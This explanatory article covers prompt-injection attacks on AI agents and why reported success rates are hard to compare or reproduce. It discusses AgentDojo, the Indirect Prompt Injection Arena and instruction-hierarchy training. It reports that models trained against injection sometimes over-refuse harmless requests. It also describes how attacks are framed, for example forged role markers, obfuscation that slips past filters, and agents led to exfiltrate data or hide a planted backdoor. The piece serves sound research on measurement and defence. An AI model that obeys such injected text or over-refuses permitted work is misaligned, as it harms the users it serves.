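# Reproducibility of prompt-injection attacks against safety-trained models

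## Prompt injection, safety training and what it means to reproduce an attack

A prompt injection is text placed in an AI language model's input to replace or add to the instructions of the model's user or developer. Security researchers have published many such attacks since 2022, but people who try one often find that it fails. They may be using a different model or a later version of the same one, or the same version may simply have answered differently this time. Whether the failure counts against the original finding depends on what the finding was and what changed between the two attempts. The terms for distinguishing these cases come partly from computer security and partly from measurement theory.

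### An instruction in the inbox

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as an email client, a browser or a command line. For example, someone might ask an agent connected to their email to summarise the morning's seven messages. One of these, a gardening newsletter, might contain a paragraph instructing any AI assistant reading it to put the newsletter first in the summary.

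The injected paragraph is harmless even if the assistant complies, but it has the same parts as a dangerous one. The payload is the whole injected text. The injected goal is the action its writer wants from the model, in this case putting the newsletter first. The framing is everything in the payload meant to make the model comply. For instance, the writer might present the request as a note from the inbox's owner or as a step that has to come before the summary. An attacker can change the goal and the framing separately, for example by using the same framing with a more harmful goal.

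Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public attack competition with a similar scenario. A user asks an agent for urgent emails, and a spoofed marketing message contains the injection. The attacker's goal is for the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

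The newsletter is an indirect prompt injection, because the payload reaches the model through material it reads while working. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the payload. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a user who tries to make a translation service do something other than translate. The victim in that case is the developer, whereas the newsletter's victim is the user.

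The software developer Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He applied it to examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before, in which a text submitted for translation made OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon the translation. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They demonstrated it on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat and listed email as one way to deliver it.

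A jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, is an attempt by the user to make a model do what its makers trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using one term for the other. His test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is that there is no prompt injection unless an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. A single payload can still involve both. No developer trains a model to refuse to reorder a summary, so the newsletter's writer only has to get the model to obey an outsider's instruction. A writer who wants the model to send a phishing message to all the owner's contacts has to do the same, and may also run into the model's training against harmful requests.

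### One stream of text

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A careless program pastes whatever a visitor types into a web form straight into a database command, so if the visitor types a piece of command, the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so the database never interprets the entry as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

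The reason is that a language model receives the developer's instructions, the owner's request and all seven emails as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Special markers show where one kind of message stops and another starts, but these markers are tokens too, and the model learns only from training how much weight to give them. David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that defences of this kind add a distinction between instructions and data on top of a technology that has none. He concluded that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and should design systems assuming that some attacks will get through.

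This diagnosis is close to a consensus. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) presents it as the common one, and adds that models also have no built-in way to decide which instruction wins when two conflict. The diagnosis complicates attempts to reproduce an attack. A tester can usually settle for good whether a given program is open to a given SQL injection, but in a language model the boundary is a learned tendency, so the answer for a given payload is a frequency that can change with the wording, the surrounding text and the model version.

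### Two kinds of training, and guards outside the model

A safety-trained model is one whose makers trained it to refuse harmful requests, to disregard instructions from untrusted sources, or both. The first kind of training is meant partly to keep the model from producing harmful content, whoever asks for it. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers are used to shape its later answers. The request in the newsletter's paragraph is innocent, so this training would not lead the model to refuse it.

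The second kind concerns where an instruction comes from. Wallace and colleagues proposed ranking the sources. In their scheme, the system message comes from the application's developer and outranks the user, who outranks anything that tools return. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on artificial conversations that demonstrated this ranking. The example responses followed lower-ranked instructions that agreed with the higher-ranked ones. When instructions conflicted, the example response was generally the answer the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction, or a refusal if there was no other way to proceed.

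OpenAI has since placed the developer on a separate level between the system message and the user. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the resulting rule formally. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and the levels are applied in order from system to developer to user to tool. Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, and Bᵢ is the set still permitted after that level. Normally Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, so a permitted response must satisfy the new instructions as well as the earlier ones. If no response would remain, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ and the instructions at level i are ignored.

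Taken literally, this rule allows a model to follow the planted request, because a summary with the newsletter at the top is still a summary and so satisfies the owner's request too. Wallace and colleagues ruled out that reading in their own training by treating every instruction found in web pages or tool results as one to ignore. Two developers who both say they train models to rank instructions by source may therefore want different behaviour in response to the same payload. If the newsletter payload works on one model and not on another, the tester has not necessarily found a defect in either.

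Wallace and colleagues note that training a model to ignore all instructions from lower-priority sources would prevent injections but greatly reduce its ability to follow instructions. Their trained model sometimes ignored or refused harmless queries. Guo and colleagues included tasks in which a permitted request looks forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure.

A guard is a filter or classifier outside the model that blocks suspicious inputs or actions. For the inbox, it might be a small program that scans each email before the assistant reads it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested such a detector with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The detector inspected every tool result and aborted the task on any sign of an injection, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent finished far fewer of its legitimate tasks. Making the agent choose its tools before it saw any untrusted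 data worked better. Attacks then succeeded in 7.5% of cases, because an assistant that has picked only the tool for reading email cannot send any.

A commercial product may combine all of these, and they look alike from the outside. If the newsletter's paragraph has no effect, the model may have ignored it, or a guard may have removed the email before it reached the model. A researcher who then sends the same payload directly to the underlying model is testing a different system.

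### AgentDojo

The detector experiment ran in AgentDojo, a test bed that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs and that many later studies use. It simulates four settings for an agent, each with its own tools and made-up data. A user task is a legitimate request, such as counting the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code from the inbox to an outside address. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, which gave 629 test cases in the first version.

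| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

Some fields in the made-up data, such as the body of an email, are placeholders for the payload. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, and the designers used these lists to put placeholders where the agent will look. If an attack failed because the agent never opened the email, the result would reveal little about whether the agent can resist injection. When the agent has finished, program code inspects the simulated world to check whether the agent counted the appointments correctly and whether it sent out the security code. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a second language model because a payload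 that hijacks the agent might also hijack the model grading it.

They report three figures: the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task correctly under attack and without harmful side effects, and the share in which the attacker's goal is met. The last is an attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks counted. In the first experiments, ASR varied widely with the task. Attacks against GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack setting, where the attacker controls much of what the tools return. One attack in the travel setting never succeeded because it required the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email out the user's personal information, and the agent often did only one of the two. More capable models tended to be easier to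 attack, probably because a weaker model may try to follow the payload but fail to complete the attacker's task. A low ASR can therefore reflect incompetence as well as resistance.

AgentDojo's designers intended it to be extended, and others have done so. In January 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, for which its staff fixed bugs in the supplied scenarios and added injection tasks such as running a program from an untrusted address. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 task pairings. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) covers 13 models from six providers in all four settings. Two success rates "on AgentDojo" may therefore come from different sets of cases, so comparing them requires knowing the versions of both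 the test bed and the model.

### Three senses of reproducing an attack

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results hold up, and its definitions are a common standard. Under ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, a result is repeatable if the researchers can reliably obtain it again themselves. It is reproducible if an independent group can obtain it using the original authors' artifacts, meaning their software, data and scripts. It is replicable if an independent group can obtain it using artifacts it developed itself.

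In the inbox example, the authors test repeatability by giving the same assistant the same seven emails again. Another laboratory tests reproducibility by using the authors' payload, mock inbox and scoring code. It tests replicability by writing its own emails and payload to see whether a newsletter can steer this kind of assistant. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match usage in other sciences, so older papers may use the terms the other way round.

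None of the three requires identical numbers. An earlier version of the guidance, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), refers to agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, with no difference large enough to change a paper's main claims. This suits language models, which can give different answers to the same input. If the newsletter's paragraph works 60% of the time, a single retry may well fail, but a second set of several hundred tries should still give a success rate near 60%.

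ACM's requirement that a second team reproduce a result on the same measuring system under the same operating conditions is hard to satisfy. Many of the models that researchers attack run on their vendors' servers, and the vendors replace these models. A second team can have every file the first team released and still lack the snapshot (the fixed version of the model) on which the payload worked.

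In CAISI's own experiment, existing attacks mostly failed against a new model, but new attacks confirmed the general claim that planted text can hijack an AI agent. CAISI staff tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor had. The strongest of those attacks succeeded in 11% of cases. The staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks held back from development. Somebody who had only rerun the old payloads would have reported that hijacking had mostly stopped working.

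The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues supports the same conclusion on a larger scale. Participants broke all 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts depending on the model, so the general claim held for each. But the organisers also identified 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, a family of openly downloadable models from Alibaba, and failed against all the closed commercial models.

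A result can also survive every rerun of the original files but shrink when the setting changes. Debenedetti and colleagues varied how their payload addressed GPT-4o. It succeeded in 45.8% of cases with neutral words for the model and the user, and in only slightly more, 47.7%, with the correct names for both. The rate fell to 23.2% with the wrong name for the user and 23.7% with the wrong name for the model. A laboratory that reruns the original files has the right names built in. One that pastes the same payload into an inbox with a different owner could lose about half the effect because the user's name is now wrong, a detail unrelated to whether email can carry an attack.

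## What counts as a successful attack

If a researcher reports that the newsletter payload succeeds 60% of the time, that could be the share of inboxes in which the assistant put the newsletter first, the share in which it did so at least once in ten tries, or the share in which a filter let the email through to the assistant. Published work calls all of these the attack success rate, but for the same payload and model, one can be several times another. Two laboratories can therefore report very different rates even when their findings are consistent.

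### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the attack success rate (ASR) from a set of test runs as an estimate of a probability that also covers runs nobody has made. Their examples are jailbreaks, but the argument applies almost unchanged to prompt injection.

Three choices define the probability. One is the success criterion, a rule s that gives 1 to a response that achieves the attacker's goal and 0 to any other. Another is the population of goals D, of which the goals in the test are a sample. The last is the threat model: what the attacker knows, controls and can spend. If the attacker gets one response per goal, the probability is

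α = Pr[s(R, g) = 1],

where g is a goal drawn from D and R is the system's response to the attack under that threat model.

In the newsletter example, the choice of criterion, population and threat model each changes α, even if the model stays the same. The criterion might be first place in the summary or any of the top three places. The population might include only requests to reorder a summary, or also requests to send a security code to a stranger. The threat model might or might not include the writer knowing the inbox owner's name. In AgentDojo, using the wrong name cut the attack's success rate by about half.

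Chouldechova and colleagues compare evaluating attacks to running a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on standard care. The difference describes the people in the trial. Concluding that other patients would benefit too is an inference, and calling the new treatment better is a judgement that also depends on side effects, cost and whether three-year survival is the right measure. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, the comparison would be invalid however many patients they enrolled. A reasonable medical study would not make this kind of mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues found it to be common in work on attacks.

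They give two conditions that together are enough to justify comparing two rates. Conceptual coherence means the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The trial with mismatched years fails this condition. Measurement validity means each reported rate is a sound measurement of its own underlying probability. A confidence interval can't show that either condition holds, because it accounts only for random sampling variation.

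### One try against many

Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The older method, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. The newer one leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for their own method. But they scored a single GCG response to each request, whereas for their own method they generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and scored only the one a classifier picked as most promising.

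If a single try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a request has a 1% chance of working on each attempt (p), the chance that it works at least once in 392 independent attempts (K) is 98%. A request that almost never works can therefore count as a near-certain success, so the gap between 31% and 89% is weak evidence of which method is better.

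Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses for every request under every setting. The one-try rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. This can happen because the one-try rate is an average over all requests, while the best-of-49 rate also depends on how the successes are spread among them. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, both rates are 20%. If each request instead succeeds a fifth of the time, the one-try rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is practically 100%. More randomness moved the model some way from the first pattern towards the second.

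They also tried the simplest attack, sending the same unmodified request repeatedly. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 responses per request at a very random setting produced at least one success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier survey of 17 jailbreak methods, which also counted the best of about 50 tries, the top method scored 88% on that model and most of the others scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the success of those methods may have come from repeated tries rather than clever design.

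Success can be counted per try or as at least one success over many tries, and either can be right for prompt injection, depending on how many tries the attacker gets. An attacker who writes a daily newsletter that an agent reads gets a new try every morning. If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 mornings is about 64%. An attacker who can plant text in only one document, which an agent will read once, has a 2% chance. The threat model should state the number of tries, because without it readers can't tell which kind of success rate is being reported.

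### Counting in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition organised by Dziemian and colleagues, shows how much an attack success rate depends on its denominator. In it, 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent calls tools such as email or a shop's ordering system, in 15 it works on code, and in 8 it controls a computer with mouse and keyboard. The organisers used four scenarios in a pilot round and excluded them from the reported rates, which therefore cover the other 37.

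Each scenario opens in the middle of a conversation. The participant sees everything so far, knows exactly which action the attack must make the agent take, and writes the text for one marked spot in an email, file or web page. The agent then has one turn, in which it may call several tools. Two judges normally decide the outcome. The first is a program that checks whether the agent took the target action, for instance by matching the name and arguments of a tool call. The second is a language model that scores the agent's final response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One criterion is always concealment, which means the response must not reveal the injection or the harmful action. The response must score above 7 on every criterion to pass.

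The organisers distinguish an attempt, in which a participant tries a payload and sees what the agent does, from a submission, in which the participant then asks for a verdict. After removing duplicates, they had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate was therefore about 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission.

| Calculation | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
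| 8,648 successes / 271,588 attempts | 3.2% | How often did one try lead to a confirmed success? |
| 8,648 successes / 67,634 submissions | 12.8% | When participants thought a try worth judging, how often did it pass? |
| Claude Opus 4.5: successes / attempts | 0.5% | How often did one try against this model lead to a confirmed success? |
| Claude Opus 4.5: 13 / 37 scenarios | 35.1% | In how many situations did anyone find an attack that worked? |

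The 12.8% partly reflects the participants' judgement, since they had seen the agent's response before asking for a verdict. The 3.2% is slightly biased because it counts as failures any attempts that worked but that participants never submitted.

The two figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 describe different risks. The 0.5% success rate per attempt is the better guide to a single try by an average participant. The 35.1% share of scenarios broken is closer to the risk a company should worry about if many people have months to look for a weakness and need to find it only once. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on this model, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios. They broke 13, which suggests that the model's weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios, although participants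 also spread their effort unevenly. At the other end of the range, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a success rate of 8.5% per attempt, and participants broke it in all 37 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because real attackers seldom see the whole conversation or know the exact tool call they need. They also asked vendors to switch off any guards. These conditions do favour attackers, but the rates average over everyone's attempts, including beginners' failures, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. A skilled attacker who starts from a payload that already works could do far better than 0.5% or 8.5%. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models, the rates were much higher.

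Even within the Arena, the models did not all face the same goals. Three of them cannot process images, so they skipped the screen-based scenarios and faced only 29 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main round. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts in the screen-based scenarios, against 8.9% in the tool-calling ones. The organisers note that it would still rank as the most vulnerable model without the screen-based scenarios, but by a much smaller margin.

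### Doing half of what the attacker wants

A payload often asks for more than one thing, and an agent may do only part of it, as with the hotel attack in AgentDojo. The Arena requires the agent to conceal the attack as well as carry it out, so an attack that the agent completes but reveals counts as a failure. For example, if a coding agent inserts a backdoor into the user's program and then mentions that it was following a comment in a file, the attack fails under the Arena's rules because the user has been warned, even though the backdoor is still in the code.

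The organisers also published the rate for the action alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Its response also satisfied the second judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5 that share was only 23.7%, so its published rate of 0.5% means it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the published rate. Gemini is 17 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 on the Arena's criterion, and about eight times as vulnerable on the action alone. The second ratio is more useful to somebody worried about an irreversible bank transfer, because finding out afterwards would not recover the money.

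The organisers took the concealment cut-off of 7 from earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data. Responses scoring 4 to 6 count as failures, although the scoring guide describes them as partial successes, in which the agent complies but shows some awareness that the instruction was odd. Most of the 41 scenarios use both judges, but seven use only the program and two use only the language model, so the overall rate averages over somewhat different meanings of success.

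Requiring several outcomes at once also makes a criterion stricter. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested payloads hidden in long documents, including code changes that a model was supposed to review. The strongest hand-written attack got Llama 3.1 8B to approve the change in 87% of cases. When a single payload asked for approval, no comments marked as essential, and no comments at all, it achieved all three in 65% of cases. For summaries of email threads, the figure fell from 70% for one goal to 48% for three. Part of the drop may come from the longer payload, which is a different attack from the original. A reader who saw only "65%" and "87%" might well think they came from two models of different strength.

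### Getting past the filter

Other work counts an attack as successful well before it achieves the attacker's goal. Wang (2026), in *AttackEval*, wrote 250 attack prompts in ten categories and ran them against a simulated email assistant behind filters of increasing strictness. A prompt succeeded if the filter let it pass. The simulated assistant is a set of rules, so no language model decided whether to obey the prompt. With the filters off, every category scored 100%. This score follows directly from the definition of success, so it is not evidence of how a language model would respond.

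Under the strictest filter, 76% of the obfuscated prompts, in which the instruction is encoded or disguised, still got through. Only 12% of those that assigned the assistant a new persona did. These numbers could help somebody who is designing a guard. They say little about whether an agent would carry out the injected goal, because passing the guard is only the first of several steps:

Pr(success) = Pr(pass) × Pr(obey, given pass) × Pr(finish, given obey).

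If 76% of payloads pass the filter, the model follows a tenth of those, and it completes half of the instructions it follows, the attack succeeds 3.8% of the time. A change that raises one of these rates can lower another. For example, encoding an instruction makes it harder for a filter to recognise, but may also make it harder for the model to read.

The most striking number in the paper, 97.6% for obfuscation combined with emotional appeals, did not come from a test at all. Wang calculated it from the rates of the separate categories, P_A and P_B:

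P_A + P_B − P_A × P_B + ε.

The term ε is a bonus for attacks that complement each other. With rates of 76% and 44%, the first three terms come to about 86.6%, so the bonus supplies the other 11 percentage points of the 97.6%. Without the bonus, the formula gives the chance that at least one of two independent prompts gets through, which fits an attacker who sends two separate emails. A single email that contains both elements must get both past the filter. If the filter detects them independently, the chance is 76% × 44%, or about 33%. The 97.6% is best read as an untested hypothesis.

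### When the goal happens anyway

The opposite problem arises when the attacker's goal can happen without an attack. If an assistant lists seven emails in random order, the newsletter will come first in one summary out of seven on average. A payload meant to put the newsletter first could then have a measured success rate of 14% without having any effect.

Liu and colleagues measured this baseline for every model and task in LongPIBench by giving each model the same documents without any payload and counting how often the attacker's goal occurred. Depending on the task, the goal is a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 for a paper, a verdict of "qualified" for a job applicant, a link chosen by the attacker in an email summary, or approval for a code change. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o show why the baseline matters. The "plain" attack adds only the instruction to the document, and the "authority"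 attack presents it as a message from somebody in charge.

| Task | No attack | Plain attack | Authority attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 2% | 48% | 82% |
| Résumé screening | 5% | 12% | 76% |
| Email summary | 0% | 1% | 69% |
| Code review | 27% | 27% | 89% |

In code review, the plain attack has a "success rate" of 27% but no visible effect, because the model approves 27% of the changes whether or not anyone has tampered with them. In the email task, the baseline is zero because a model is very unlikely to include a particular stranger's link in a summary by chance. The résumé results are less clear. Each rate comes from 100 documents, and the 95% intervals around 5% and 12% overlap, so the plain attack may have had a small effect or none.

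Subtracting the baseline helps with stronger attacks. The authority attack raised approvals from 27% to 89%. Assuming it did not lead the model to reject any change it would otherwise have approved, the attack reversed 62 of the 73 rejections per 100 changes, or about 85%. An attacker who only wants a change approved can ignore this distinction, but a researcher measuring the payload's effect has to subtract a separate baseline for each model, because baselines differ between models. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that was further trained to resist injections. With no attack present, it gave a high rating to 15% of the papers, compared with 3% for the original model.

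A high baseline can also mean that the goals were badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests from the survey of 17 jailbreak methods. Models had complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak. Many of the requests turned out to be innocent, such as one for advice on using dating apps. The reviewers found that, of ten requests listed under political activities, one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if the model complied, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The survey had presented its high success rate in this category as evidence that the models were breaking an explicit prohibition. A prompt-injection test could likewise count harmless compliance as a successful attack if the injected goal were something the user would have been happy for the agent to do.

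### Mistakes by the judge

The judge, whether a program, a model or a person, stands in for the success criterion and sometimes gets it wrong. Two numbers describe its errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. If the true probability is α, the expected measured rate is

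TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems, both with α at 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of successes but counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate averages 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate averages 46%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both systems.

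Prompt-injection success rates are often far below 50%, and at such low rates false positives cause most of the measurement error. For example, a judge might recognise 90% of successes and miscount 1% of failures as successes. In 2,000 attempts on a robust model, 10 of which succeed, it would count 9 of the successes and about 20 of the failures, giving a measured rate of about 1.5% when the true rate is 0.5%. In 2,000 attempts on a weaker model, 170 of which succeed, it would count 153 of the successes and about 18 of the failures, giving a measured rate of 8.6% when the true rate is 8.5%. The weaker model is 17 times as vulnerable but appears only about six times as vulnerable, even though the judge's error rates are the same for both. Most of the Arena's scenarios require a program to confirm the action before an attack can count, which guards against this inflation better than using a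 language model alone as the judge.

Changing the judge can even reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion that scored the same attack in two ways. A rule-based judge put its success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. At least one judge must be badly wrong about at least one model, but it is impossible to tell which from the rates alone.

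A program that looks for fixed strings also makes mistakes. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, planted instructions in industrial paperwork such as safety data sheets and suppliers' offers, then searched the models' output for telltale text. In one test the payload was meant to leak a confidential reference number. Claude noticed that the passage looked out of place, but repeated the number when warning about it. The attack succeeded if the criterion is that the number got out, but not if the criterion is that the model obeyed the attacker. In another test Claude reported that it had ignored an instruction to change a price to one cent and had used the real price. A program that searched the whole output for the planted price would find it in that report and record a success, although Claude had done what its user would want.

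### An average that fits none of the models

Watson and colleagues ran 3,000 tests with a payload, split equally among five models, and counted 1,953 successes, an overall rate of 65.1%. The success rate varied widely between models.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

No model's result is within nine points of the 65.1% average, which depends on the choice of three small open models and two commercial ones. With Qwen as the only open model, the same data would give 52.1%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the result describes a mixture of models that no company would deploy. A replication that swapped one model for another could get a very different average even if every model behaved as before. The Claude result would also be difficult to repeat because the paper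 calls the model Claude 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Claude Sonnet 5 in another.

The average also combines two threat models. In half of the tests, the researchers put the payload inside a source document, where a dishonest supplier could put it, and 57.0% of the attacks succeeded. In the other half, they added it to the end of the prompt, and 73.2% succeeded. An attacker can do that only after gaining some control over the company's software or the person typing the request. The 57.0% figure is the relevant one for a company that takes documents from strangers but writes its own prompts, though it is also an average over five very different models.

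## Why a payload fails against a safety-trained model

Suppose the newsletter contains an instruction to send a phishing message to everyone in the owner's address book, and the assistant sends nothing. The reason this attempt failed helps predict whether the next one will work. If the model refused because phishing is harmful, the same framing might still get it to forward an invoice to a stranger. If the model ignored the request because it came from a newsletter, it would probably ignore a request to forward the invoice too.

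There are at least six possible explanations, and each suggests a different check.

| What happened | What the tester might see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model judged the goal harmful and refused | A refusal that mentions phishing | Keep the framing and inject a harmless goal |
| The model recognised that the instruction did not come from its user | An ordinary summary, perhaps with a warning | Have the user make the same request |
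| The framing relied on a message format this model does not use | An ordinary summary | Keep the goal and change the framing |
| The model tried but lacked the ability | An incomplete or malformed email | Have the user ask for the same action |
| A guard blocked the newsletter or the outgoing email | An error, a missing email or a sudden stop | Send the same input to the model without the guard |
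| The model's response varied by chance | A different result on the next try | Repeat the attempt many times |

An ordinary summary fits several of these explanations. A refusal is ambiguous too, because developers train models to refuse for more than one reason.

### Training about goals and training about sources

Training against harmful requests targets the goal of the request. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in the Google DeepMind report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that even a perfectly safe model could follow an injected instruction, because it may look legitimate to the model. They use "safety" for avoiding harmful output in normal use, and "security" for withstanding deliberate manipulation. In their analogy, a battery's failure rate is a question of safety, and how easily an attacker can make it fail remotely is a question of security.

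Instruction-priority training teaches a model to treat instructions according to their source. For their web-browsing examples, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model to write instructions into search results, rewarding it when it confused the model under attack. A model that has learned to answer as if the injected text were absent doesn't mention the injection. But some of their other examples called for a refusal, such as when a user told the model to become a different assistant with no restrictions. Either kind of training can therefore produce a refusal, possibly in the same words.

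Google DeepMind also used successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues generated many thousands of payloads that worked on their model and put them into varied conversations. To get good responses for training, they added a warning about private information to the prompt and kept the responses in which the model did what its user had asked. They trained the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. The trained model often recognised the injected instruction, and in one example it warned the user. Payloads made for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, but new attacks made for Gemini 2.5 succeeded against it much more often than the old ones.

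In a newer account from OpenAI, Guo and colleagues describe training tasks in which a higher-ranked message sets a simple rule, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message to get the rule broken, tests it and revises it within a limited number of tries. The target model then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that pass a small program's check for the rule. The researchers kept the rules easy because a model might break a difficult rule only through lack of ability, regardless of which message ranked higher. After this training, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on an internal set of fixed prompt-injection attacks rose from 44% to 100%.

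When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalise refusals, the model refused too much. Tests that used only attacks would have favoured this version, because its average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But its score on permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Models also learn which sources to follow from data that nobody designed for that purpose. In ordinary training conversations, the model's answer nearly always follows the system message, so the model learns to follow text in that position, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains. Some attackers therefore forge the markers that label a message as coming from the system or the user. A forged marker can give the payload extra influence if it resembles one the model has learned. Otherwise it has no such effect, which is one reason a payload that works on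 one family of models may fail on another.

### When the model obeys but cannot finish

Shi and colleagues describe payloads that told Gemini to email the user's private information to the attacker, with a placeholder marking where the information should go. The model often sent the email with the placeholder still in it. The attack failed under their criterion because the attacker received no private information, but the model had still followed the attacker's instructions. A slightly more capable model might have filled in the placeholder.

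The type of data the attacker wanted to steal had a similar effect. Password reset tokens were harder to steal from a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences than passport or social security numbers were. The researchers think this was because the tokens averaged 65 characters, whereas the numbers had ten or fewer. Nobody had trained the model to protect reset tokens in particular, so the tokens were probably just harder to copy correctly.

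Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested a defence that takes a base model with no general training in following instructions and trains it on only one task, here summarising product reviews. The defence is meant to make the model treat an injected instruction as more text to summarise. They tested three small models trained this way with 72 payloads for each of two goals: adding a particular word to the summary and revealing the date. On average, the payloads succeeded 9.7%, 11.1% and 25.0% of the time on the three models, compared with 100% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on the same reviews.

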